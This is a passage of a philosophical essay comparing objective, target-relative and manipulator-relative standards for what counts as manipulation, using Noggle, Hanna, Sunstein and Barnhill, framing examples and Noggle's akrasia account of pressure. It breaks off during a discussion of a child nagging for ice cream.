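# Objective standards for manipulation and the mistake account

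## What theories of manipulation try to explain

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that philosophers usually distinguish from both coercion and rational persuasion. Everyday examples include guilt trips, flattery, nagging and misleading hints. The standard literary example is Iago, the soldier in Shakespeare's *Othello* who tricks his general, Othello, into believing that Othello's wife, Desdemona, is having an affair with the officer Cassio, which leads Othello to kill her.

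Iago manages this with few outright lies. When Cassio hurries off to avoid Othello, Iago remarks that it looks suspicious. According to the synopsis in the Folger Shakespeare Library's *Othello*, he hints at knowing more than he will say while warning Othello against jealousy. In *Othello Act III Scene III*, Othello asks whether Cassio is honest, and Iago only repeats the word. "He echoes me," Othello complains, and concludes that a man as honest as Iago must be holding back something terrible. Later Iago gets a handkerchief that Desdemona has dropped, and it turns up in Cassio's possession. By the end Othello believes something false, feels a jealousy that nothing in Desdemona's conduct warrants, and gives a stray handkerchief far more attention than it deserves.

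A theory of lying can't fully explain manipulation, because some manipulators don't lie. The philosopher Robert Noggle, whose work is central to this debate, made this point early on. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) listed eight cases that all seem manipulative, including a swindler's lie, Iago's insinuations, a temptation and an adult's sulk, and asked what they have in common. The answer can't be deception, because the sulker's friend knows that the sulker is upset and gives in anyway.

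### Ordinary manipulation

The word also appears in debates about free will, in cases where a demon or a neuroscientist rewrites most of someone's mind at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls this global manipulation and contrasts it with ordinary manipulation. Its examples of ordinary manipulation include making someone feel guilty about their preferences, getting them to doubt their own judgment, threatening to withdraw a friendship, and nagging. Ordinary manipulation is the kind that has proved so hard to define.

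None of these tactics looks like coercion or rational persuasion. A coercer makes the consequences of refusing so bad that any reasonable person would give in, whereas a friend who threatens to sulk makes refusing unpleasant but still leaves it open. Nor is a sulk evidence that the sulker's plan is the better one. But manipulation can't be defined as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, because plenty of innocent influence also fits that description. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer very little information about what they are like from day to day, and a graphic warning about smoking may give a smoker no new information. Neither is obviously manipulation, so a theory has to find what else distinguishes them from the guilt trip.

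Another question is how much the word "manipulation" covers. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man named Smith wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him, but the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower and makes a scene until the police talk him down and bring him back to the clinic, which then admits him. Noggle calls Smith's effect on the police psychological manipulation, because he led them to believe he was a suicide risk. He calls the effect on the admitting officer situational manipulation, because Smith left the officer with no other option. In 1996, Noggle had been reluctant to call situational cases manipulation at all, and compared the difference between the two kinds to that between riding a horse and herding cattle. The dispute over norms for beliefs, desires and emotions is about psychological manipulation.

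### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Most theories fall into three rough families. According to one, a manipulator bypasses the reason of the target, the person being influenced. Subliminal advertising, as people commonly imagine it, would be a perfect example, because a briefly flashed message gets the viewer to buy a drink without thinking. Hardly any ordinary tactic works like that. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) describes a presidential candidate, Jones, who is privately very sceptical about God but quotes Scripture at rallies to win over religious conservatives. These voters do reason. They want a president who is like them, and they conclude from what sounds like evidence that Jones is. A defender of the theory could reply that Jones subverts their reason by giving them bad evidence. Gorin answers with a case in which the arguments are good. Jacques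 is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, hoping that he will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them and does so. James seems to have manipulated Jacques, even though he exploited no bias and caused no panic.

Another family of theories centers on trickery. Deceiving someone means tricking them into a false belief, but trickery in the wider sense means leading them into any faulty mental state, whether a belief, a desire, an emotion or a pattern of attention. This fits Iago very well. It also fits the guilt trip, whose target comes to feel more guilt than they should. It fits open pressure badly. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, gives the example of Taylor, who needs a cheap room in an expensive city and ends up in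 a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. Taylor hates drinking but joins in because he feels he must to keep the room. He may be right that he would lose it if he refused, and it is hard to point to anything faulty in what he believes, wants or feels.

Pressure theories start from cases like Taylor's. Pressure here means making refusal unpleasant, but not so unpleasant as to amount to coercion. In an early account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it because refusing would be awkward. On this view, manipulation sits on a scale between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. Iago hardly fits on this scale. He gets Othello to distrust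 his wife by arranging for a handkerchief to turn up in the wrong place, without making it unpleasant for Othello to trust her. Most writers who discuss pressure accept this, and say only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

Several philosophers say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. That covers the cases, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) proposed that the link is akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment of what it is best to do. On this proposal, pressure is manipulative only when it works by getting the target to act akratically. Others doubt that all manipulation shares a defining feature. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble clear cases to varying degrees. The dispute continues, with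 Noggle and Cohen publishing rival books on manipulation within months of each other in 2025. De Marco and Davies introduce a debate between the two in *Manipulation*, an editorial for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*.

### Noggle's three levers

The most influential trickery theory comes from Noggle's 1996 paper. It compares manipulating a person to operating a machine by adjusting "psychological levers": belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has norms for its ideal setting, and people ordinarily try to keep their own levers close to it. Manipulative action is "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these ...". Because nobody's levers are ideally set to begin with, Noggle adds that the manipulator tries to move them further from the ideal.

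There are two norms for beliefs. The first is that a belief should be true, which is why lying counts as manipulation. The second is that a person should attend to a belief if, and only if, it is true and relevant to the situation. A red herring breaks the second norm even when it is accurate, because it either brings something irrelevant into the target's reasoning or crowds out what is relevant. Omissions can break it too, as when a charity collects for a good cause without telling donors how much of the money goes to its managers' salaries, a fact relevant to their decision.

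The norm for desires is that they should match the person's own judgment about what there is most reason to do. In Noggle's example, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, and if conditioning was the cause, Skinner acquired a desire to move without thinking there was a reason to. Temptation violates the same norm. When Satan reminds the fasting Christ of his hunger and of his power to turn stones into bread, he is trying to make a desire stronger than Christ's own judgment would allow. A desire can meet the norm even if the judgment it matches is a bad one.

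Finally, emotions should be appropriate. The belief behind an emotion should be true, and Othello's jealousy fails this standard because Desdemona has been faithful. The emotion should also be of the right kind and strength, so that someone who has reason only for regret doesn't fly into a rage. Noggle, drawing on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, adds a norm about attention. Emotions make some things stand out, and these should be the things that matter. Fear does this when it fixes someone's attention on an approaching tornado. Sulking abuses the same mechanism. Suppose Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knew what he wanted, but his preference now weighs more with her than it should.

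These norms are much more about the direction in which one person tries to move another than about the method. A vivid description of starving children may play on someone's feelings, or it may be honest moral persuasion if the speaker is trying to make the listener as sad as the suffering warrants. Conditioning is manipulation in the Skinner story, but it is therapy when a psychologist uses it to help a patient want what the patient already judges worth doing. Noggle thinks this is a strength of the theory, because a list of forbidden techniques would fail to distinguish such cases.

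### Whose norms?

Nobody has a procedure for working out which facts are relevant to a decision, and sensible people disagree about which feelings are appropriate, such as whether an occasion calls for anger or only annoyance. When the manipulator and the target disagree about what is relevant or appropriate, or when both are wrong, the formula doesn't determine whether the influence is manipulative until we specify whose idea of the right setting counts. Noggle recognized this problem and set out three solutions.

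An objective standard depends on what is true, relevant, well supported or fitting, whatever either party thinks. (An emotion is fitting when its object has the features the emotion presents it as having, as when someone fears something dangerous.) A target-relative standard depends on the norms the target accepts for themselves. A manipulator-relative standard depends on what the influencer believes would be ideal for the target. Noggle chose this last standard in 1996, partly because it makes manipulating someone parallel to lying to them. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls such views "influencer-centered" and asks how hard influencers must try to see things from the other person's side before their beliefs about that person's ideals count. Claudia Mills, who describes manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, also uses the manipulator's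 view of which reasons are bad. Jason Hanna, by contrast, has argued for an objective standard. Anne Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent about which standard applies.

Noggle illustrates the difference with a story about a cancelled picnic. Peter, Paul and Mary have been planning a picnic, and Mary has to cancel. Some sadness is appropriate. But Paul dislikes Mary, though Peter doesn't know it. Paul wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her for cancelling.

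By an objective standard, whether Paul is manipulating Peter depends on whether Mary has done anything to deserve anger, not on what Paul and Peter think. Mary had no choice, so she has done nothing to deserve it, and Paul is manipulating Peter.

By a target-relative standard, whether Paul is manipulating Peter depends on Peter's own ideals. Peter may well think it wrong to be angry with people for what they can't help, in which case Paul is pushing him away from his ideal. But if Peter thinks friends should keep their appointments whatever happens, then anger is the right response by his own ideal, and Paul is not manipulating him.

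Under a manipulator-relative standard, whether Paul manipulates Peter depends on what Paul believes. If Paul thinks the occasion warrants only regret but stirs up anger anyway, he manipulates Peter. If his dislike of Mary has led him to believe sincerely that she let them both down, he doesn't manipulate Peter, however unfair he is to her.

Now suppose that Mary made up her excuse and that neither man suspects it. Anger is then fitting, so by the objective standard Paul is getting Peter to feel the right emotion, though only by luck. By the manipulator-relative standard, Paul is still a manipulator if he thinks the anger is undeserved, because he wants Peter to make a mistake. The target-relative standard gives no clear answer. By Peter's general rule about when to be angry, Mary deserves anger, but that afternoon he believes, based on what she told him, that she has done nothing wrong.

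## The case for an objective standard

Under Noggle's manipulator-relative standard, Paul isn't manipulating Peter if he honestly believes that Mary let them both down. Defenders of an objective standard think this is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two of them, the philosopher Jason Hanna and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Both have written about "nudges", which are subtle, non-coercive influences such as putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler recommended nudges to get people to choose better. Critics complained that nudges manipulate people, and settling that complaint requires some idea of what manipulation is.

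### Hanna's and Sunstein's definitions

In a 2015 article quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna described manipulation, or at least one kind of it, as the intentional use of nonrational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". On his view, the manipulator's opinion of a reason or mental state doesn't determine whether it is a bad one. His book *In Our Best Interest* (2018) defends paternalism, which Andrew I. Cohen explains in a review as interfering with a person's choices, against or without her endorsement, to protect her from harm. The eighth chapter deals with the objection that shaping people's preferences for their own good is manipulative. Using Hanna's definition, one could answer that a frightening picture on a cigarette packet may well work by nonrational means, but it doesn't manipulate smokers if it improves their deliberation by giving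 them a better sense of the danger.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, also starts from deliberation. He holds that influence is manipulative insofar as it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. How much is sufficient depends on the decision, so manipulation comes in degrees. He calls the standard "objective, not subjective", because it depends on whether the influencer has in fact engaged the chooser's deliberative capacities, whatever the chooser believes. He therefore rejects the target-relative standard. Sunstein doesn't discuss the manipulator's beliefs at that point, but the words "in fact" seem to make them irrelevant as well. On that reading, an advertiser can manipulate his customers even if he thinks he has given them plenty to reflect on.

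How much someone deliberates is different from how good the resulting beliefs and feelings are. Barnhill, in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, a commentary on Sunstein's article, argues that a person can manipulate by providing "bad inputs" to a response that is properly nondeliberative. For example, a baker might pump the smell of fresh bread over stale loaves. His customers don't need to reflect more on whether the smell is appetizing. They react to it as they should, but the smell is a bad input. Sunstein concedes in a footnote that such quick, legitimate reactions complicate his definition. His later book, *Manipulation* (2025), offers two different accounts and accepts that a single definition may not cover everything. An account based on norms for mental states easily covers this case, because the customers come to believe something false about the bread.

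Stated in terms of such norms, the objective standard comes to this. A manipulates B when

1. A influences B's beliefs, desires, emotions or pattern of attention;
2. A does so intentionally;
3. as a result, these fall further short of the norms for them than they otherwise would have; and
4. what the norms require depends on what is true, well supported, relevant or fitting, whatever A and B think about it.

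Hanna would add that A uses nonrational means, a condition that turns out to matter a good deal.

Intention is one of the conditions, but it covers less than it did in Noggle's 1996 account, which required the manipulator to be trying to lead the target astray. In the present account, A has to intend the influence but needn't intend, or even suspect, that it will make B's attitudes worse. Similarly, a host can make a guest ill by intentionally serving them peanuts, without intending the illness.

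Some writers would drop even this much. Sunstein would not, because although cold weather and snow affect people's choices without prompting much deliberation, he thinks it more useful, and truer to ordinary language, to reserve "manipulation" for intentional efforts. Software is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that tries different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones sell more products. It could easily settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it deliberately. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that often can't be found in such cases, and concludes that the problem needs a different analysis. A defender of the objective standard could more simply delete condition 2, since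 the fault in the user's beliefs or feelings is the same without it.

### Sincere misleaders

The main argument for an objective standard concerns people who mislead others sincerely. Noggle himself discusses three examples. A racist stirs up fear of another group because he believes the group is dangerous. An advertiser uses non-rational persuasion to sell something he believes in, an example Noggle owes to Gillian Brock. A sulker, often a child, demands attention because he thinks his troubles matter more than other people's. None of them is trying to move anyone away from what he takes to be the right attitude, so none of them is manipulating anyone by the manipulator-relative standard.

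Comparing the racist with a cynic shows why this seems wrong. Two candidates give the same speech, with the same ominous footage and tone of voice. One believes every word, while the other thinks the group is harmless and just wants the votes. Both audiences acquire the same groundless fear in the same way. It would be strange to say that only the cynic manipulated the audience, when the only difference is what the speakers privately thought.

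Noggle accepts the result. He says that calling the sincere sulker a manipulator makes no more sense than calling someone a liar for saying what he honestly but wrongly believes. He denies that this excuses anyone: "Manipulation is a vice, but there are other vices as well". We can criticize the racist for his racism, which calls for refutation and education, and the sulker for his selfishness. Noggle even thinks the sincere racist may do something worse than the pretender, because the sincere racist really holds the pernicious beliefs.

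This is a good reply to anyone who argues that the racist acted badly and must therefore have manipulated people. But it works less well for the advertiser, because it isn't clear which other vice the advertiser has. Noggle says only that some advertising practices may be immoral without being manipulative, and that believing certain advertisements would be as eccentric as believing that the earth is flat. Eccentricity isn't a wrong done to customers, so the comparison doesn't identify the advertiser's vice.

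Racism doesn't fully explain what is wrong with the speech either. Suppose a pamphleteer, as racist and as sincere as the candidate, sets out his case with premises and a conclusion. His readers may end up just as prejudiced, but many people would still see something further wrong with the candidate's ominous footage. That further wrong can't be racism, because the two men are equally racist, and the natural word for it is manipulation.

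But the comparison is also awkward for the objective standard. The pamphleteer meets all four conditions, because he intentionally influences his readers and leaves them with false beliefs and unfitting fears. So does a history teacher who passes on a wrong date in good faith. Hanna's extra condition excludes both, since neither uses nonrational means. The sincere misleaders therefore support Hanna's version much better than they support the four conditions alone.

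Completely sincere misleaders are also rarer than the argument suggests. The racist may believe that the group is dangerous but still know that the crime in his footage was a freak event. In that case he is trying to convince viewers that the crime is typical when he knows it isn't, and the manipulator-relative standard already counts this as manipulation. Likewise, an advertiser may love the car but know that it won't make anyone young. Noggle hints that wholly sincere advertisers may not exist.

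Other theories could account for the remaining sincere misleaders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron thinks that a manipulator may simply want to get his way and be reckless about how he does it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks give her too little attention. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but she is plausibly manipulating them into guilt. Werner argues that even an influencer-centered account must consider whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person's ideal state are valid. If the sincere racist and the sincere advertiser are manipulators because they never took care to find out whether they were right, their cases count against a purely manipulator-relative standard but don't establish an objective one.

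A case in which someone takes great care and is still wrong would decide between carelessness and objective error. Suppose Paul asks Mary's sister, who is usually reliable, why Mary cancelled, and she tells him that Mary had a better invitation. Paul is indignant and makes Peter indignant too. Mary was in fact ill. Peter's anger is unfitting and Paul stirred it up on purpose, partly by his tone of voice, so by an objective standard he manipulated Peter, even with Hanna's condition added. That is hard to believe, because Paul seems to have made an honest mistake and shared it. Racist beliefs are different because they are, in Noggle's phrase, "culpably false", which may be why people are so reluctant to acquit the racist.

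An objective standard has a practical advantage. Noggle admits that to decide whether Smith is manipulating Jones into anger, one has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. All of this is hard to find out about a stranger. Noggle concludes that it is better to teach people to examine their own intentions than to set up a system of blame or punishment. But a consumer agency investigating a misleading advertisement can't rely on the advertiser's self-examination. An objective standard lets it examine the advertisement and the product instead.

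### Barnhill's definition

People who disagree about the sincere racist may be using the word "manipulation" differently. Anne Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point, and her 2014 definition leaves it open. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions such that the person "falls short of ideals for belief, desire, or emotion" in a way that is "typically not in her self-interest" or that probably works against her interests in the situation at hand. "Directly" excludes changing the person's options or surroundings. The definition doesn't mention the manipulator's own ideals, and Sunstein, who quotes it with approval, thinks its standard is best taken as objective. But Barnhill's remark about usage makes it misleading to list her as a defender of that view.

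The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, in later work, she suggests applied ethics often doesn't need an agreed definition of manipulation. She finds it more useful to ask what makes people call an influence manipulative, and whether influence of that sort is a problem. The racist's speech presumably seems manipulative because it frightens people without good grounds, and one can object to that without deciding what to call it.

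The clause about self-interest makes a difference when falling short of an ideal benefits the target. The night before an exam, a student is too nervous to sleep, and a friend warmly tells her that she is better prepared than she is. She believes it and sleeps well. Her confidence goes beyond her evidence, so without the clause this would count as manipulation, which seems a harsh description of ordinary kindness. With the clause, it isn't manipulation, because encouragement like this usually helps people and probably helps her.

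Sunstein objects that the clause excludes too much, because a dealer might manipulate a buyer into a car that the buyer ends up loving. But Sunstein overlooks the word "typically". Falling for a dealer's tricks is usually bad for the buyer, so Barnhill can still count the sale as manipulation even if this buyer was lucky.

Barnhill's clause is harder to apply to well-meant manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Suppose he exaggerates how dangerous the partner is. Exaggerated fear is typically bad for people, which suggests that Irving is manipulating Tonya, but exaggerated fear of a violent partner may typically be good for them, which suggests that he isn't. The answer depends on how broadly we describe the way Tonya falls short,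 and Barnhill's wording doesn't settle how broad the description should be.

It seems simpler to say that Irving manipulates Tonya and then ask whether he was right to. In his 2025 book, Sunstein likewise defines manipulation before judging it. He says a manipulative act might be good, as when someone manipulates a spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health. The drawback of leaving out the self-interest clause is that the student's kind friend also counts as a manipulator, though a harmless one.

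### True beliefs and good evidence

The norms for belief look like the most secure part of an objective standard, but there is more than one candidate. Noggle's original norm is that a belief should be true, and another is that the evidence should support it. Both are objective, because whether evidence supports a conclusion doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

A manipulator can use misleading evidence to argue for a true conclusion, so the truth norm has to be applied to every belief the manipulator causes, not only to the conclusion. Suppose that Desdemona really had been having an affair with Cassio, and that Iago planted the handkerchief without knowing about it. Othello's belief in the affair would be true, but he would hold it because of a trick. A defender of the truth norm can point out that Othello would still believe something false, namely that Desdemona gave Cassio the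 handkerchief.

That doesn't help when all the beliefs along the way are true. Sunstein describes a homeowner who truthfully tells a naïve buyer that the house has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. The buyer wrongly concludes that the house is in good condition, so the truth norm gives the right answer. But a salesman might be selling a remedy that works and has been tested in ten good studies. Seven favor it and three don't, and all ten together justify about 70 percent confidence that it works. He shows a customer only the seven favorable studies, and she becomes almost certain. Because the remedy works, her near-certainty is closer to the truth than 70 percent confidence would have been, but it is further from what the whole of the evidence supports, which is another ideal for belief.

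The opposite conflict is also possible. Suppose a doctor tells a patient about every trial of a drug, fairly and in full. The trials all favor the drug, but by bad luck they are misleading, and the drug doesn't work. The doctor has given the patient a false belief, even though all the evidence supports it.

"Evidence" here could mean the evidence that the target has or all the relevant evidence there is. The three cases come out as follows.

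| Case | Is the conclusion true? | Does the target's own evidence support it? | Does all the relevant evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner who mentions only the past ten years | No | Yes | No |
| Salesman who shows seven studies out of ten | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not near-certainty |
| Doctor who reports every trial | No | Yes | Yes |

The target's own evidence is a poor test, because a skilled deceiver makes sure that it supports what he wants the target to believe. Truth is also a poor test, because it clears the salesman and, if manipulation doesn't require an intention to mislead, counts the honest doctor as a manipulator. Only the test of all the relevant evidence counts the homeowner and the salesman as manipulators and clears the doctor. A defender of an objective standard should probably adopt this test, although nobody has a procedure for deciding which evidence is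 relevant.

Even this test doesn't cover every selective argument. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* discusses a persuader who gives a sound argument but leaves out relevant information to get her listener to accept the conclusion. She thinks an informed and conscientious person would accept it on all the available evidence. If she is right, and the listener ends up no more confident than that evidence justifies, his belief is true and well supported, but he doesn't see the considerations on the other side. Calling this manipulation requires Noggle's further norm that people should attend to what is relevant.

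### Survival rates and death rates

Attention matters even more when nobody leaves out information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 percent of patients survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die. A patient who hears one figure can easily work out the other. The two groups therefore have true beliefs and the same evidence, but they differ in how much attention they give to the possibility of death.

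So by an objective standard, whether the surgeon manipulates the patient by choosing the survival figure depends on how much weight he should give the possibility of dying. If the operation is plainly the best option and the patient is more frightened than the odds justify, the survival figure brings him closer to the right attitude, so it isn't manipulation, even if the surgeon chose it because she wanted the fee. If the operation is optional and a one in ten chance of dying should make anyone hesitate, the figure moves him further from that attitude and is manipulation, even if the surgeon sincerely thinks she is calming an anxious man. A manipulator-relative standard reverses both verdicts if the greedy surgeon privately thinks the patient should refuse.

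Some defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to present the figures one way or the other, and that even if she gives both, one must come first. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and is bound to bump into people. If he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, he can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, the surgeon can't avoid influencing her patient, but that doesn't make every deliberate use of that influence innocent.

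Other framings leave out information. In Sunstein's example, officials warn people that if they don't take some precaution, their chance of dying from heart disease will triple. This is true, but their risk rises only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Unlike the surgeon's patient, they can't work out the missing number from the one they're given. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to call the warning manipulative, at least mildly, though it might be justified if it saved enough lives. He is less critical of officials who emphasize what people lose by wasting energy rather than what they gain by saving it, because people can still assess the overall effects.

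A true and complete statement can also draw attention to the wrong thing. Sunstein mentions compulsory labels on genetically modified food. He says opponents can plausibly call them manipulative because the labels arouse concern where there is no objective reason for it. Supporters presumably think there is such a reason. Under an objective standard, the two sides can't settle whether the labels are manipulative until they settle whether the food gives any reason for concern.

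### Reasons instead of norms

Some philosophers put the idea in terms of the target's reasons. Moti Gorin, in a 2018 chapter quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it needn't bypass or subvert the target's rationality. In his example, James gives Jacques the best arguments against God's existence in the hope that Jacques will kill himself. If the arguments are sound, Jacques's new belief is true and well supported, and it isn't obvious which of his mental states is faulty. But James doesn't care whether Jacques has good reason to believe or do anything. He picked those arguments because he expected them to work. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) similarly defines manipulation as influence toward some goal by means whose use isn't explained by the purpose of revealing reasons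 to the target.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 version, also quoted in the encyclopedia, is more detailed. It says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. They may fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Acting for the wrong reason is like believing a truth on bad evidence. If the operation is best for the patient, but he agrees to it only because "90 percent" sounds comforting, he does the right thing for a poor reason. Renzo can therefore count much well-meant influence as manipulation, including influence that leaves its target better off.

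But under Renzo's definition, a manipulator must be trying to make people respond badly to their reasons. The sincere racist thinks his listeners have excellent reasons to be afraid and that he is helping them see this. On the most natural reading, then, he isn't a manipulator under Renzo's definition, just as he wasn't under Noggle's in 1996. Counting him as a manipulator requires a definition more like Hanna's, in which only the use of the means has to be intentional.

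The encyclopedia's main objection to these accounts is that they don't specify which reasons count. Philosophers distinguish objective reasons from subjective ones. A hiker about to eat a poisonous berry has an objective reason to stop, even if nothing she knows gives her a subjective one. They also distinguish moral reasons from prudential ones, which concern a person's own good. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator. Suppose he makes her feel guilty enough to tell him where it is. She had an overwhelming moral reason to tell him, so if moral reasons count, he got her to respond better to her reasons. If only her own aims count, he got her to act against her reasons. If her self-interest counts, the answer may depend on how confessing affects her sentence. The encyclopedia acknowledges that making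 someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation.

One could answer that every objective reason counts according to its actual weight. This is again an objective standard, and it raises the same difficulty as asking how prominent the risk of death should be in the patient's mind. Two surgeons who agree on every figure can still disagree about how much a patient should mind a one in ten chance of dying.

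## Manipulation as inducing a mistake

Under an objective standard, as under Noggle's original one, manipulators leave their targets with some fault in what they believe, want, feel or notice. Nagging often seems to leave no such fault. A parent whose child has asked for an ice cream forty times knows exactly what the child wants. Teenagers who press a friend to smoke may truthfully warn him that they will mock him if he refuses. Someone who uses emotional blackmail, such as threatening to withdraw a friendship, may mean the threat. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Noggle accepts that nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't seem to involve trickery, although it seems quite natural to call them manipulation.

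In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. This definition covers both trickery and pressure, but it doesn't show what they have in common. Perhaps "manipulation" is like "jade", which refers to two different minerals that happen to look alike. Noggle thinks we should accept this only reluctantly, after a serious search for a common feature. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation belongs partly to deception and partly to coercion. That doesn't supply the common feature, because some peer pressure involves no deception and some misdirection involves no pressure.

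### The argument from akrasia

Noggle's 2020 solution depends on akrasia, the failing of someone who thinks he should go to bed but watches another episode. The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose that A wants B to do X, but B thinks it would be better to do Y instead.

1. To put pressure on B, A attaches a reward to doing X or a cost to doing Y.
2. If the reward is big enough to make X the better option, B has good reason to do X, and A has made an ordinary offer.
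3. If the cost is big enough to make X the better option, B again has good reason to do X, and A has coerced B.
4. Manipulative pressure is neither an ordinary offer nor coercion, so the reward or cost must be too small to make X the better option.
5. If B does X anyway, B chooses what B judges to be the worse option, which is akrasia.
6. An akratic choice is a mistake, and so is adopting a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure and trickery are therefore both ways of getting people to make mistakes.

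Cohen (2025) reconstructs the argument along these lines in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, and quotes Noggle's central claim that "manipulative pressure can only succeed when the target mistakenly chooses the lesser good".

Let *g* be how much B prefers Y to X before A does anything, and let *p* be the penalty that A attaches to Y, both as B sees them. If *p* is greater than *g*, X is now the better option and B can give in rationally. If *p* is less than *g*, Y is still better, and B can give in only by acting akratically. The same comparison applies when A offers a reward for X instead.

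Noggle's 1996 paper already contained part of this solution. It described "motivational akrasia", in which a person's strongest desire isn't for what she believes there is most reason to do. Noggle treated this as a fault in the desire and used it to explain temptation. A parent whose strongest desire is to buy the ice cream, although he thinks he shouldn't, has this fault, so the original theory could already have counted some nagging as manipulation. In 2020 Noggle located the mistake in the choice itself and made akrasia the mark of all manipulative pressure.

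The two papers can explain the same tactic differently. In 1996 Noggle said that Hansel's sulk over dinner gets Gretel to give his preference more weight than it deserves. If that is how it works, she may sincerely conclude that they ought to have Chinese food after all, and then agreeing to it isn't akratic. But she may instead still think that it's her turn and they ought to have Lebanese food, and give in because she can't face an evening of sulking. In that case her mistake is in what she chooses, not in her judgment. Some tactics probably work in both ways. In another of the 1996 examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning layoffs, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. The reminder fixes her attention on something irrelevant, and the bullying may then get her to agree against her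 better judgment.

### An ice cream before dinner

How the argument applies to nagging depends on the advantages and disadvantages the target sees. Suppose a father is driving his son home for dinner when the boy sees an ice cream van. The father values refusing at 10 points, because the boy will eat his dinner and won't learn that nagging works, and buying the ice cream at 3 points, for the pleasure it would give. So he prefers refusing by 7 points. The boy then starts to nag, and he won't stop until they get home.

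| Situation | Cost of the nagging, as the father sees it | Value of refusing | Value of giving in | If the father gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drive is short and the father feels well | 4 | 6 | 3 | He acts akratically |
| The drive is long and the father has a migraine | 9 | 1 | 3 | He acts reasonably |
| The drive is short, but the boy falsely threatens to scream all night | 9, though it would really be 4 | 1, though it would really be 6 | 3 | He acts reasonably on a false belief |

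On the short drive, the father still thinks refusing is the better option. If he pulls over anyway, he acts akratically, and by Noggle's argument the boy has manipulated him. When the father has a migraine, the nagging is bad enough to outweigh the dinner and the lesson about nagging, so pulling over is reasonable. He makes no mistake, and it seems to follow that the boy hasn't manipulated him. In the last case, the father chooses sensibly given what he believes, but he believes it because the boy tricked him.

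Real parents don't keep accounts like this, and it can be hard to tell whether the father's judgment failed or his willpower did. After ten minutes of noise, he may stop thinking about tomorrow's nagging. For the moment he thinks it best to give in, so he isn't akratic, but he is overlooking something relevant. Noggle's theory has the advantage that we don't have to find out which failed, because the father has made a mistake either way.

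Nagging is also well suited to producing akrasia. The fortieth request gives the father no new information and may be no more unpleasant to hear than the first, but by then he is tired of resisting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related suggestion by the philosopher Michael Cholbi. He draws on the idea of "ego depletion", which holds that resisting temptation uses up self-control, and suggests that this depletion can lead targets to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

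The migraine is more awkward for the theory. The boy says the same things on the short drive and the long one, with the same persistence and the same purpose. It would be strange if he manipulated his father on one drive and not the other because of a headache he may not know about.

### Attempts and influences

We could avoid this result by defining manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do. In 2020, Noggle called manipulation "the attempt to get someone to make a mistake", and whether the boy is attempting that doesn't depend on his father's state of mind. But on that definition the boy may not be manipulating his father on either drive. He is trying to get an ice cream, and he would be just as happy if his father thought carefully and decided that it was a good idea. He probably has no view about whether his father is acting against his own judgment.

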